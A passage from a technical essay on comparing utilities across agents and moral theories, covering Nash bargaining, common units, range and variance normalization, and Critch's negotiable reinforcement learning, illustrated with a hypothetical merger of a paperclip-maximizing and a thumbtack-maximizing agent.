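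Scale invariance also prevents a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are large. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Under the first theory, spending all her savings on fertility treatment scores 10 and spending them on contraception scores −10. Under the second, these scores are reversed. Spending them on bed nets against malaria scores 3 under both. If each theory controlled half the money, the effects would cancel out and both would end up at 0. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution puts everything into bed nets. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten does not change this result, but maximizing the sum of the two theories' scores would then put everything into contraception.

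Even so, a theory with little credence can prevail if its rival scores the fallback much lower. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that scores option A at 1, option B at 0 and the fallback at −1,000, and 1% credence in a theory that scores A at 0, B at 1 and the fallback at −1. The condition Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the Nash solution is B. Both options improve on the fallback so much under the first theory that choosing B over A barely reduces its gain.

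Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections concern compromise and the division of decisions. Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so the method favours outcomes that give every theory a moderate expected gain. This seems to explain why many donors want to split their money between causes. But with linear utilities, the method is indifferent between a 60-40 split and a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause with 60% probability and to the other with 40%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery.

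The other objection uses the example of Jenny, who has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The table gives the scores under the utilitarian theory first, then under the common-sense theory.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
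| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution to each is to flip a fair coin, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate gives the same answer either way, as long as the theories value the two choices independently.

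Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the relevant options are the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters together, so she should. The reply is stronger for a merger, because the agents are already bargaining over everything their successor will do.

They also give each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. The fallback is what the theories would do with their own shares. Since credence already affects the fallback, they use Nash's original solution with equal bargaining powers to avoid counting credence twice.

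In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, one that normalizes the theories by a measure of spread such as the variance. But in the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

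## Measuring utilities against something outside them

Bargaining gives an exchange rate between the agents' utilities only as a by-product of a deal. One could try to find the rate before a deal by looking for the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa thought utility lacked.

The simplest outside measure is a resource that both agents value. Suppose they could receive extra steel alongside any of the eight options, and that a tonne adds 5 to the paperclip agent's utility and 1 to the thumbtack agent's. If a tonne counts equally for both, *r* is 5, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the merged agent picks A by 60 to 50. If a tonne adds 10 to the paperclip agent's utility instead, *r* is 10 and the merged agent picks B by 70 to 60.

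In the first case, getting A instead of B is worth ten tonnes of steel to the paperclip agent, and getting B instead of A is worth ten tonnes to the thumbtack agent, so the choice depends on the agents' weights. In the second case, the paperclip agent would give up only five tonnes to get A instead of B. We can learn these amounts from the agents' choices between options and steel, but those choices don't show that a tonne should count equally for both agents, so a sceptic about common units can still reject that assumption.

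### Why each tonne must add the same amount

Suppose the thumbtack agent has limited use for steel, so its first tonne adds 1 to its utility and its second adds only 0.5, while the paperclip agent gains 5 from every tonne. Then *r* is 5 if we measure it by the first tonne, and A wins, but 10 if we measure it by the second, and B wins. The thumbtack agent would have twice as much influence just because it already owned some steel. The method gives a single rate only if each agent's gain per tonne stays constant.

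A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a similar rule for moral uncertainty that gives a dollar the same value under every theory. The commenter argued that giving every theory's utilities the same range makes our behaviour depend on far-fetched outcomes, whereas most real decisions involve small changes. Armstrong objected that a dollar's value reflects only an agent's present situation, so two almost identical utility functions could get very different weights.

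The commenter saw problems too. A theory on which dollars hardly matter gets an enormous multiplier, although using a broader basket of resources might help. Diminishing returns can also shift nearly all the money to one theory if the multipliers are repeatedly recalculated. Suppose a person has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and each theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it. The person starts by dividing $100 equally. To make an extra dollar count the same for both theories, we multiply each theory's utility by the money it currently receives. The best division is then 60-40. If we recalculate the multipliers there, the best division becomes about 69-31, then 77-23, and the less probable theory's share shrinks toward zero. Calculating the multipliers only once would prevent this, but the result would depend on the starting division.

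In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong later described several of the earlier scales as prices. An agent's range, for example, is the most it would pay to take control from a nemesis that always picks its worst option. But the agent pays in its own utility, so the price isn't an outside measure.

### Units that are not goods

Caradonna and Raines generalize the tonne of steel. What they need from it is an operation that anyone can describe without mentioning preferences. Let *x* be a situation and φₜ(x) the same situation with *t* extra units of something. They call φ a transfer function if it meets two conditions:

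φ₀(x) = x

φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

A virtual commodity consists of a transfer function and the amounts that one can feasibly add or remove in each situation. Under the transfer function, adding zero units changes nothing, and adding *t* units and then *s* more is the same as adding *t* + *s* units at once. Steel is a virtual commodity, and so is multiplying every quantity in a bundle of goods by eᵗ, even though nobody could buy that.

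A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function *u* if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every situation and every feasible amount. Each extra unit then raises utility by exactly 1, wherever the agent starts. For a virtual commodity to serve as an agent's unit, the agent must always prefer more of it, and adding the same amount to two situations must never reverse the agent's preference between them. The choice of commodity then determines the agent's utility function up to an additive constant.

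A curved rescaling can remove diminishing returns by turning shrinking gains into equal ones, but the rescaled function no longer ranks gambles by their expected utility.

Caradonna and Raines also prove that every smooth utility function without flat points has some unit of this kind, so having a unit doesn't show how one agent compares with another. They call several utility functions interpersonally comparable only if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

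### When a common unit exists

Suppose one agent scores 1 for every paperclip and another scores 1 for every thumbtack. A bundle of one paperclip and one thumbtack raises both utilities by 1, so it can serve as their common unit. Now add a third agent that scores 1 for every item of either kind. Any bundle that raises the first two utilities by 1 each raises the third by 2, so the three have no common unit. If we halve the third agent's utilities, the original bundle raises all three by 1 and can serve as their common unit.

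The general test uses gradients, which measure how fast a utility function rises as each feature of the situation changes. A common unit exists if and only if no combination of the agents' gradients with coefficients that add up to 1 equals zero in any situation. Here the first gradient plus the second minus the third is zero, and the coefficients 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the test fails. The theorem behind this test assumes that the number of independent gradients is the same in every situation.

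The first two agents would pass the test at any scale. For example, if the thumbtack agent scored 10 per thumbtack, a paperclip and a tenth of a thumbtack together would raise each agent's utility by 1.

The running example has the same problem. The theory needs situations that vary continuously in at least two dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a bare list of eight options, but it does apply to gambles that give each option some probability. Let the unit be a shift of probability to B, half of it from E and half from H. Replacing E with B is worth 0 to the paperclip agent and 10 to the thumbtack agent, and replacing H with B is worth 50 and 0. The average gains are 25 and 5, so *r* is 5 and A wins. If two thirds of the probability comes from H instead, the average gains are 33.3 and 3.33, so *r* is 10 and B wins. In general, if a share *h* comes from H,

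r = 50h / (10(1 − h)) = 5h / (1 − h),

which can be any positive number.

This unit depends on E and H, even though neither agent would want the successor to choose either one. If A and B were the only options, any shift in probability that helped one agent would hurt the other, and there would be no common unit.

Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among several available units requires further economic or normative reasons. For these two rivals, every exchange rate has a unit that supports it, so the theory alone does not narrow the choice.

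### One theory behind three rules

Arrow said he had no objection to adding up utilities "if there's something to add", and a common unit is meant to provide that something. Caradonna and Raines prove that, in larger groups, a planner must rank situations by the plain sum of comparable utilities if the planner uses only the comparisons that the unit supports, treats everyone alike and otherwise respects Arrow's conditions.

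The next case involves gambles over a finite set of money prizes. Everyone prefers more money, so they agree on the best and worst prizes. The table shows which unit leads to each rule.

| Rule | Adding to the common unit means | Utilities to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | Shifting probability among the prizes in a fixed direction that everyone likes | Expected utility divided by the gain per unit |
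| Relative utilitarianism | Shifting probability from the worst prize to the best | Expected utility scaled to equal ranges |
| Nash welfare | Moving away from the worst prize so that everyone's gain over it grows by the same percentage | Logarithm of the gain over the worst prize |

The first row shows why Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Many directions are available, and each gives different weights. The second row is a special case in which the gain per unit is proportional to each person's range.

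For Nash welfare, write *p* for a gamble and *z* for the worst prize. Adding *t* units gives

φₜ(p) = eᵗp + (1 − eᵗ)z.

Each person's expected gain over the worst prize is multiplied by eᵗ, which adds *t* to its logarithm. The sum of these logarithms ranks gambles in the same order as the Nash product.

If the group's preferences are varied enough, these three rules and certain mixtures of them are the only possibilities. For gambles over eight options, the theorem applies only if there are at least eight agents, so two rivals could also have other kinds of unit. The rivals also don't share a best or worst option. A shift from H to A helps the paperclip agent and hurts the thumbtack agent, so it can't be their unit. The Nash unit suits them better if we replace the worst prize with their fallback, a war that both want to avoid. One unit is then the same percentage increase in each agent's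 gain over war.

Money can fail as a common unit even among ordinary households. Caradonna and Raines imagine three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, which spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. One standard measure of a household's welfare is the income that would leave it equally well off at fixed reference prices. On this measure, the households lose a total of about 1.55 if the government taxes the first good and 1.31 if it taxes the second, so it should tax the second.

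But these three measures have no common unit. Their logarithms do, which is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. Using logarithms, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, so the government should tax the first good. The original measure counted a given percentage loss three times as heavily for the third household as for the first. Counting it equally for everyone is also a choice that a planner would have to defend.

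A common unit shows that a planner can consistently treat people's gains and losses as amounts of the same thing. Caradonna and Raines do not claim to measure what anyone feels, and a unit of utility could feel stronger to one person than to another. The mind Jevons imagined, which felt everything a thousand times as strongly as an ordinary one, could still share a unit with it.

### Imagining oneself as each agent

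Harsanyi looked for the outside measure in an imagined observer's preferences. These extended preferences, which Greaves mentions as an alternative to a separate ranking for each person, rank combinations of a person and an outcome, such as being Ann with an apple or being Bob with a strawberry. If one observer's preferences over gambles among these combinations satisfy the axioms, a single utility function covers both people, so their utilities are measured in the same unit.

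Suppose an observer has an equal chance of becoming the paperclip agent or the thumbtack agent. Choosing A over B would bring 50 more paperclip units in the first case and 10 fewer thumbtack units in the second. If the observer is indifferent between A and B, *r* is 5. We could also build the agreed weights into the chances. If the observer has a 60% chance of becoming the paperclip agent and is still indifferent, *r* is 7.5.

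Two observers could give different answers, and neither rival could sensibly serve as the observer. The paperclip agent cares about how many paperclips exist, not about who it is, so it would give no weight to the satisfactions of being a thumbtack maximizer. A human observer might do better with Ann and Bob, because the observer has also been hungry and disappointed. For the two machines, the rate would probably depend more on the observer's imagination than on either agent.

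### Anchoring two moral theories

Moral theories often agree about something, and that agreement can serve as another outside measure. Carr describes several proposals in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Jacob Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value the theories agree on and using that difference as the unit for both.

This works well when two theories disagree about only one thing. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 on the second. If the alternative is an empty world worth 0, giving both theories the same range would divide the second theory's values by five, so the same 100 humans would be worth only 20. Someone who came to care about animals would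 then have to care less about people, which seems a clear mistake.

It is harder to say what counts as agreement in other cases. Sepielli proposed that if two theories agree about the ratio between two differences in value, those differences are equally large on both theories. Suppose one theory is utilitarianism and the other is a form of prioritarianism that gives extra weight to the worse off by valuing a life at the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if we save her. The theories agree that saving Betty adds as much value as saving Annie. Each rescue is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty were both 64, each rescue would be worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the rate would be about 16.5. The same two theories can't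 have both rates, and Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

Tarsney instead matches theories on a kind of reason they share, such as pleasure. This can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose one theory values a unit of pleasure the same as a unit of knowledge, a second values a unit of knowledge the same as a unit of beauty, and a third values a unit of beauty the same as two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value in every theory, one unit of pleasure equals two. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring a person with these beliefs to have some explanation of why a good's value changes between theories. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this requirement assumes a good has equal value across theories by default, which the sceptic denies.

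### Average and total utilitarianism

A common scale anchored to a small private choice, such as whether to have a cup of tea, depends on the population size *N*. If the tea gives one person an extra unit of well-being, the total rises by 1 and the average by 1/*N*. Treating these gains as equal makes one unit of average well-being worth *N* units of total well-being.

*Moral Uncertainty* discusses Brian Hedden's example of a policy that raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average well-being. Let the original average be *h*. The total rises by 6 billion × *h*, and the average falls by h/2. If the theories match at a population of *N*, that fall counts as N × h/2. A person with credence *q* in average utilitarianism and the rest in total utilitarianism should reject the policy if

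q × N/2 > (1 − q) × 6 billion,

that is, if *q* is above 12 billion / (12 billion + N).

| Population at which the theories match | Credence in average utilitarianism needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.99999999% |
| 6 billion | Above two thirds |
| 24 billion | Above one third |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | Above about one in 10⁹⁰ |

Someone who matches total and average utilitarianism at a population of one should favour the policy unless they are almost certain of average utilitarianism, while someone who matches them at 10¹⁰⁰ people should oppose it unless they are almost certain of total utilitarianism. With equal credence in both theories, the verdict even depends on whether they are matched at the population before the policy or the one after it. Gustafsson's objection is that the rate would have been different a century ago, and the same problem arises here within a single decision.

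Hedden concluded that no choice of scale would work, because one theory would always dominate for small increases in population and the other for large ones. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that such dominance does not show that a comparison is wrong. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to treat the end of the world as less bad just to keep this hypothesis from dominating the decision.

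The reply seems right about dominance, but it doesn't help us choose *N*. Everyone could agree how bad the end of the world would be without first deciding whether Teller was right. But with average and total utilitarianism, we have yet to settle how large the loss is on a common scale.

### A scale that every theory shares

*Moral Uncertainty* argues for a universal scale, on which every theory's judgments already have a definite size. MacAskill had compared choice-worthiness to electric charge. We can measure charge in coulombs or some other unit, but an object's charge doesn't depend on which unit we choose.

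On this view, two theories could rank every gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman values her family's welfare more than that of strangers because of her relationship to her family. She might come to believe that such relationships add no value, so her family matters only as much as strangers did before. Or she might decide that she is related to everyone in the way that matters, so strangers matter as much as her family did before. Both changes give her the same ranking, but the first might fittingly disappoint her and the second might fittingly fill her with wonder. *Moral Uncertainty* calls the second view an amplified version of the first. She would act on the amplified view more often if she had 20% credence in it than she would act on the first view if she had 20% credence in that.

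The book also describes Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But if we give every theory the same range or variance, his remaining values must count for more each time he loses one, until none are left.

If these amplifications are real, a person can spread their credence over different versions of a theory. Averaging then gives the same answer in any unit, because all the versions are on one scale. The person still has to decide how probable each version is. For this, *Moral Uncertainty* relies on the intuition that a prioritarianism that values a typical person's extra year of life about as much as utilitarianism does is more credible than one that values it a million times as much.

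Ross had also suggested inferring the comparison between theories from a judgment about which decision is right. If 10% credence in a theory is enough to make its preferred option appropriate, the difference between the options must be at least nine times as large on that theory as on its rival. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this is backwards, since we wanted the comparison in order to find the right decision.

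The case for a universal scale seems much weaker for rival agents than for moral theories. Multiplying all the thumbtack agent's utilities by ten produces an amplified version of it, but it is unclear what would make one version the true one. A moral theory includes reasons why acts are right or wrong, which might determine how much is at stake, while a thumbtack maximizer may have only its ranking of gambles.

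### Carr's proposal

Carr tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. A person spreads their credence directly over hypotheses about how choice-worthy each option really is. The expected value of an option *a* is then

sum over λ of (credence that the true choice-worthiness of *a* is λ) × λ.

Every hypothesis is about the same quantity, the option's true choice-worthiness, so we can average across the hypotheses, just as someone unsure of a parcel's weight can average its possible weights without comparing theories of parcels.

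Something still has to determine the numbers λ. Suppose a person is 60% confident that A is better than B by 50, and otherwise thinks that B is better by some amount *y*. They should choose B if 0.4 × *y* is greater than 0.6 × 50, so *y* must be above 75. In the earlier version of this choice, B was better by 10 units of the second theory, so this is the earlier threshold of 7.5 per unit, stated without naming the theories. Ron Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* therefore seems right to object that Carr's proposal leaves such comparisons unjustified, but it also argues that people can apply the method in practice despite this difficulty.

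## Which options and whose probabilities the scale depends on

Normalizing by the range or the variance needs no outside measure, but the result depends on which options we include and, for the variance, on the probability we assign to each. An agent's preferences don't determine the set of options or their probabilities. Changing either can change what the merged agent does, even when the change involves only options it would never pick.

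### An option that nobody would choose

Suppose we add a ninth option to the running example, worth 50 to the paperclip agent and −10 to the thumbtack agent. Both agents prefer A to the new option, so the merged agent would not pick it at any exchange rate. But the new option is the thumbtack agent's worst, so it doubles that agent's range from 10 to 20, and under range normalization *r* falls from 10 to 5. B's score drops from 70 to 50, and the merged agent switches to A, which still scores 60.

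The other scales change too. Under variance normalization, *r* falls from 5 to about 3.5, and A still wins. Under mean-max normalization, *r* falls from 10 to exactly 7.5, so A and B tie.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post that defines several tests for such scales, thought that nobody should be able to favour one moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that the theory considers nearly neutral but its rival considers extremely good or bad. But the commenter also saw a counterargument, that someone who doesn't yet know which outcomes are possible should set an exchange rate between the theories in advance and keep it after finding out.

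Gonczarowski and Segev's version of the range rule prevents this kind of rigging because it measures each agent's range only over the Pareto frontier, so *r* is 5 with or without the ninth option. They derive this insensitivity to dominated options partly from a weak version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies only if removing an option leaves unchanged each agent's best utility and its worst utility on the frontier. With this rule, a modeller doesn't have to decide whether to include disasters that everyone would reject. Dhillon and Mertens, by contrast, wanted a set of options wide enough to contain each person's best and worst in some "universal" set.

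Extreme options still matter if they lie on the frontier. Suppose the ninth option is instead worth −50 to the paperclip agent and 10.1 to the thumbtack agent. It is Pareto optimal, because no other option gives the thumbtack agent as much. The ranges over the frontier become 150 and 10.1, *r* rises to about 14.9, and B beats A by about 89 to 60. The new option again changes the decision, though it scores only 30 itself.

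### Copies of existing options

Adding four exact copies each of A and H to the original eight options makes nothing new possible. The ranges are still 100 and 10, so range normalization still gives a rate of 10 and picks B. But ten of the sixteen options now lie 50 away from the paperclip agent's average, up from two of eight, so the variance of its utilities rises from 625 to 1,562.5 and their standard deviation from 25 to about 39.5. The thumbtack agent's standard deviation is still 5, so under variance normalization *r* rises from 5 to about 7.9, and the merged agent switches from A to B, which now wins by 61.6 to 60.

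Copying only A would change the result of mean-max normalization. With four extra copies of A, the paperclip agent's average utility is 33.3 below its maximum, and the thumbtack agent's is 6.7 below its own. The exchange rate between their utilities falls from 10 to 5, and the merged agent switches from B to A.

A measure over options offers a way out, since a copy can share the probability of the original instead of bringing its own. Let *s* be the total probability of A and H, divided equally between them, and suppose the thumbtack agent's good options have a total probability of one half. The standard deviations are then 50√s and 5, so variance normalization gives

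r = 10√s.

B wins if *s* is above 0.5625. The original eight options, counted equally, gave an *s* of 0.25. But these agents already treat B, C and D as copies of one another, and E, F and G as copies of one another. If we count each group once, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is about 7.1, so A wins by only 60 to 58.3.

Merging exact copies doesn't help with near copies. Suppose the four extra versions of A and of H each differ slightly from the original. There are then twelve distinct options, *r* is about 9.1, and B wins. Only when the differences reach zero do the twelve options merge into four, at which point *r* drops to 7.1 and A wins.

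The same difficulty arises in research on voting and machine learning. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding near copies of existing alternatives should hardly change the reward function that an algorithm learns from human feedback. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) looks for similarly stable weights for combining an AI system's scores on many tasks. It criticizes an earlier method based on Voronoi diagrams, which assign each point in a space to the nearest alternative, because that method can give very similar alternatives very different weights. Any such method needs a measure of how similar two options are. Rival agents would have to negotiate this measure too, because the paperclip agent gains if A and H count as rare.

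### Armstrong's tests

Stuart Armstrong compared five of the scales on three tests. The first is whether copies make a difference. The second is whether an agent's unit stays the same when its utilities are reversed, so that its best option becomes its worst. The third is whether the scale ignores distinctions that no agent cares about.

| Scale | Ignores copies | Same unit when utilities are reversed | Ignores irrelevant distinctions |
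|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to maximum | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean absolute difference | No | Yes | No |
| Variance | No | Yes | No |

The third test concerns complete plans, which Armstrong used as the options. Suppose the merged agent will face one of two situations, each with probability one half. In the first, it chooses among the original eight options. In the second, it chooses between two options that differ by 60 for the paperclip agent and not at all for the thumbtack agent. A plan names one option for each situation, so there are sixteen plans, and we count them equally. The variances of a plan's expected utility are

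paperclip agent: (1/2)² × 625 + (1/2)² × 900 = 381.25

thumbtack agent: (1/2)² × 25 = 6.25.

The rate is the square root of 381.25/6.25, or about 7.8, so in the first situation the merged agent picks B.

Now suppose that the documents in the second situation may be in blue or black ink, with equal chances. Neither agent cares, but a plan can now specify a different choice for each colour. The paperclip agent's variance becomes

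(1/2)² × 625 + (1/4)² × 900 + (1/4)² × 900 = 268.75.

The rate falls to about 6.6, and the merged agent picks A. The expected range is 80 for the paperclip agent and 5 for the thumbtack agent whether or not we distinguish the colours, so range normalization gives a rate of 16 in both cases.

Armstrong considered this failure a big worry because every real decision comes with countless details like the colour of the ink, and we could not safely leave them out when using the variance scale. He thought the range was crude, but it was the only scale that passed all three tests.

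His former collaborators reached the opposite verdict from much of the same work. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the range and call variance normalization "the uniquely best" of these methods. They object that the range ignores how options are distributed between the extremes, which is also why it passes Armstrong's test on copies. If we want the scale to reflect that most of Sophie's options are ordinary, we have to count or weigh those options, and the scale then depends on how we do it.

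### One decision or all of them

We also have to choose which decisions the measure covers. Narrow normalization rescales the utilities for each decision separately, using only the options available then. Broad normalization uses one scale for every decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a version of this that uses the expected range or variance across all the sets of options the decision-maker might face.

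This version of the broad rule removes the problem with the ink because it averages the variances of the separate decisions and never forms complete plans. The paperclip agent's expected variance is half of 625 plus half of 900, or 762.5, and it stays the same if we divide the second situation into two equally likely halves. The thumbtack agent's is 12.5, so *r* is about 7.8 whether or not we divide the situation. Armstrong's third test therefore counts against variance only if we treat whole plans as the options.

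Narrow normalization can make a person's choices cyclic, so that they choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove this using three options and three theories.

| Option | First theory (credence 0.4) | Second theory (credence 0.3) | Third theory (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options available, the side with more credence wins on every narrow scale.

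1. Between X and Y, the first and third theories favour Y, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
2. Between Y and Z, the first and second theories favour Z, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
3. Between Z and X, the second and third theories favour X, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Someone who holds X and can swap it for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X will accept all three swaps and end up with X again. If the scale is instead set once using all three options, the theories' numbers are already comparable, because each theory assigns the values 0, 1 and 2. The expected scores are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so the person prefers Z to X and refuses the third swap.

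MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord see the circle as a reason against narrow scales, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to the fact that a narrow scale cannot treat one decision as more important than another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow scale gives both the same stakes in every decision.

An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows how badly a scale can go wrong when it depends only on the available options. Under one policy, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the scale, each child's preference counts for one point, and the extra toys win by four to one. If we add, for each of the other four children, a possible outcome in which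 that child dies instead, one toy becomes a tiny fraction of that child's utility range, and the cure wins easily.

Peitler and Schlag nonetheless prove a theorem in favour of each approach. Arrow required that the ranking of the available options not depend on preferences about unavailable ones. He also assumed that it would not depend on which options were available. Given Peitler and Schlag's other axioms, keeping the first condition and relaxing the second leads to a sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the available options. If we relax the first and keep the second instead, the scale runs over all possible options. With two agents, the theorems require at least eight possible options, a minimum the running example just meets.

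They recommend the narrow scale for bargaining, because a fair compromise should depend on what the parties can achieve, not on options they would never agree to. They recommend the wide scale for public policy, where officials make a series of yes-or-no decisions and need to be consistent. A merger resembles both cases, because the agents bargain once but their successor then makes many decisions. If the successor used a narrow scale, the paperclip agent would win every disputed yes-or-no decision because of its larger weight, and the thumbtack agent would have little reason to sign. The agents would do better to compute a single scale over everything the successor might face.

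The drawback of a broad scale is that the agents may not know enough to compute it. It requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all possible options, whereas a narrow scale requires looking only at the available ones. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not how to make it. That reply may be adequate for moral philosophy, but engineers need a specific number to build the successor.

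### When to fix the scale

Even with a single scale, the winning option can depend on when the agents compute it. Suppose that before choosing among the eight options, the successor must accept or decline a shipment worth 20 to the thumbtack agent and nothing to the paperclip agent. It will accept at any positive exchange rate. If the agents compute ranges before the shipment decision, over plans that cover both choices, the thumbtack agent's range is 30, *r* is 3.3, and A wins by 60 to 43.3. If they wait until the successor has accepted, that range is 10, *r* is 10, and B wins by 70 to 60.

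A successor that recomputed the scale over time would therefore plan to choose A but later choose B. The two agents can prevent this by fixing the scale when they sign, but they would prefer different dates. They could also set the scale as if they were at some earlier time, before either knew what it would be able to do, but they would still have to agree on which time to use.

The scale can also shift as the agents become more capable. Suppose one utility function rises in proportion to resources and another levels off. Going from one eight-billionth of the world's resources to all of them multiplies the first function's range by eight billion, but might only double the second's. The exchange rate would then differ by a factor of four billion depending on whether we compute the scale from what an ordinary person could do or from what a very powerful AI could do.

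For scales that use probabilities, learning creates a similar problem. A measure over options based on the decision-maker's current credences changes with every new piece of evidence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that a person might then have to choose an option knowing that, once they chose it, they would wish they had chosen another. They instead use the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign before having any evidence. This prior never changes, but it may differ between agents.

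### Agents with different beliefs

Suppose the paperclip agent's prior gives A and H a total probability of 0.25, and the thumbtack agent's gives them 0.64. The formula r = 10√s gives a rate of 5 under the first prior and 8 under the second, so each agent gets the outcome it prefers when its own prior is used. Averaging the two priors gives a rate of about 6.7, at which A wins.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord respond that variance normalization adds no problem here, because combining the preferences of people with different beliefs is already problematic. That is true for gambles whose odds are in dispute. But the range over a list of known outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, while the variance does, so in that case variance normalization introduces a disagreement that range normalization avoids. The difficulty is smaller for moral uncertainty, where one person's probabilities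 can be used for all the theories.

The general problem affects Harsanyi's sum itself. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will have a red tint to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will have a green one.

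If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. But they could tell it to give Alice everything if it sees red and Bob everything if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate, so both prefer this policy. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed-weight sum of their utilities can't match it. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is below one third, gives Alice the whole cake if her share is above two thirds, and splits the cake in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, one person can still expect no more than 20.

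Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must change the weights as evidence comes in. After an observation *o*, the policy maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(u₂),

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first agent had given to the observation and E₁(u₁) is that agent's own estimate of its expected utility, and likewise for the second. When the robot sees red, equal weights become nine to one in Alice's favour. If the agents have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, the weights stay fixed, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

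The paperclip and thumbtack agents might sign at a rate of 5, at which A beats B by 60 to 50. Suppose their successor then observes something, perhaps the weather, that the thumbtack agent had considered twice as likely as the paperclip agent had. The thumbtack agent's weight doubles relative to the paperclip agent's, and B now wins by 70 to 60. In effect, the agents have bet some of their influence on the weather. Critch's rule determines how the weights should change, but it still needs initial weights with an exchange rate built into them. It also assumes that the agents already know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

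Brandl, by contrast, doubts that a shared decision-maker should honour such bets. The economist Philippe Mongin proved that if the agents and the group all maximize expected utility, each with a single set of beliefs, the group can satisfy the Pareto condition only by copying one agent's preferences, unless all the agents have the same beliefs or the same utility function. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the problem to agents who may be unsure about the probabilities themselves, and shows that even slightly different views can leave a planner relying on one individual's preferences.

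Mongin responded by questioning the Pareto condition. Alice and Bob both favour the bet on the cake, but only because their beliefs about the colour conflict. Each needs a chance of winning above two thirds, and no single belief about the colour would give both of them that. Brandl therefore applies a Pareto condition only where differences in belief don't matter. Together with axioms like those for relative utilitarianism, this leads to a rule that averages the agents' beliefs and adds up their utilities after scaling each agent's utilities from 0 to 1. The theorem requires at least three agents, but the same rule can be applied to Alice and Bob. Their average belief gives red and green equal chances. Splitting the cake scores 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33, and the bet scores 1, so the robot would split the cake.

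This seems the better answer for a government, because it need not help citizens bet against each other on a question that at least one of them has badly wrong. Rival agents have less reason to accept it, because each expects only 20 from the split, and either could propose Critch's contract, from which both expect 27.

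## Whether equal influence is the right aim

A government and a pair of rivals can use the same weighted sum for different purposes, and they can also want different scales for it. Scaling utilities to have equal ranges or equal variances is meant to give every party the same influence for the same weight. A scale could instead reflect how much each party has at stake, which would give some parties far more influence than others.

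### Three uses for a scale

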